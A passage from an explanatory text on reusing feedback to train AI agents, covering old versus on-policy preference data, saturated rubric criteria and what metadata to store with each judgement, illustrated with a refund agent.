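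Older feedback can still be the better choice for a model early in its training. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice...?*, compared training on pairs of a model's own responses with training on pairs from UltraFeedback written by other models. A preference model, not a person, labelled both kinds. The table shows the change in length-corrected AlpacaEval score after one round of training.

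| Model | Its own responses | Other models' responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +9.5 | +3.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | +5.6 | +12.7 |
| Phi-2 | −1.6 | +0.2 |

After Zephyr had trained on the other models' responses, a second round of training on its own responses added 12.5 points, compared with 3.0 for another round on theirs. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model benefits first from varied responses and later from high-quality ones, which by then are often its own. These models are small and old, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. The pattern suggests that feedback on a previous agent could give a new one a useful start before experts judge the new agent's own work.

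*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) warns that public preference datasets often contain responses from outdated models, which can make training worse. One remedy is to give older feedback less weight. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which the weight shrinks exponentially with age. If it halves every six months, for example, a year-old preference counts a quarter as much as a new one. This suits tastes that change gradually better than it suits the refund policy, which changed overnight and affected only some verdicts.

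### Criteria that stop separating outputs

A correct criterion can stop being useful for training. Suppose a refund agent improves until every run checks the delivery date. The criterion for that check now adds the same amount to every reward, so it has no effect when GRPO compares the runs. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a criterion saturated. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of rubrics, describe saturation as inevitable when the rubric never changes. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) likewise argues that graders need to change along with the policy.

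Tian and colleagues trained a small model to write video scripts and replaced saturated criteria as they appeared. In one case, all eight scripts included the elements the user had requested. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier supernatural events, and the scripts then received different scores. They kept criteria that every script failed, since those may show what the model still has to learn.

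The model scored 75.8 out of 100 when the replacement criteria targeted flaws in the current scripts, 74.0 when they described desirable qualities, and 72.0 with a fixed rubric. Language models wrote and applied all the criteria. In a small check, computer science students preferred the scripts from the flaw-based method in 38 of 60 pairs and the others in 13. By the next pass through the data, 24.5% of the new criteria had also become saturated, counting only the 846 that had separated the scripts at first and were still in use.

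A criterion's scores also need to differ between outputs for a reason that matters. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) rewards a model for writing criteria whose scores separate the outputs and correlate with correct final answers. For a refund agent, an expert would have to judge whether the difference between outputs matters.

A saturated criterion is still worth keeping as a test. A replacement agent may not check the delivery date even though the old one always did, and a developer who had deleted the criterion might not notice.

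### What to store with each judgement

The feedback record needs more than the prompt, output, criterion, score and reason if another agent is to benefit from it.

| What to store | Example for the refund agent | How it helps later |
|---|---|---|
| Agent version | The model, its settings and its tools | A developer can separate the old agent's faults from the new one's. |
| Instructions in force | The prompt, any stored rules and the 30-day policy | A developer can find the verdicts that a new policy affects. |
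| Full trajectory | The order record, each action and every message | An expert can apply a new criterion to an old run. |
| Rater | The support expert, or the AI grader and its version | A developer can keep human and AI verdicts apart and ask the same expert again. |
| Rubric version | The exact wording, score levels and weights | A developer won't combine scores that mean different things. |

The tools belong in the record because changes to the software around a model, like those at Keeta, can also affect the agent's performance. The rubric version matters even when a criterion's name stays the same. If "says when the money will arrive" once allowed "within a week" but now requires a date, the old and new verdicts are not comparable.

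Agent Gym already stores some of this information for its rules. It records who approved each rule, when, for which cases and under which section of the company's rules book. It also computes a fingerprint of the rules book, a short code that changes whenever the text does. A developer could store the same kind of code with every score and use it to find judgements made under an older policy.

Full trajectories often contain personal information. Before annotators see a conversation, Meta's process filters out details that could identify someone. The shop could remove the customer's name and card number, but it would have to keep the delivery date to regrade the refund.
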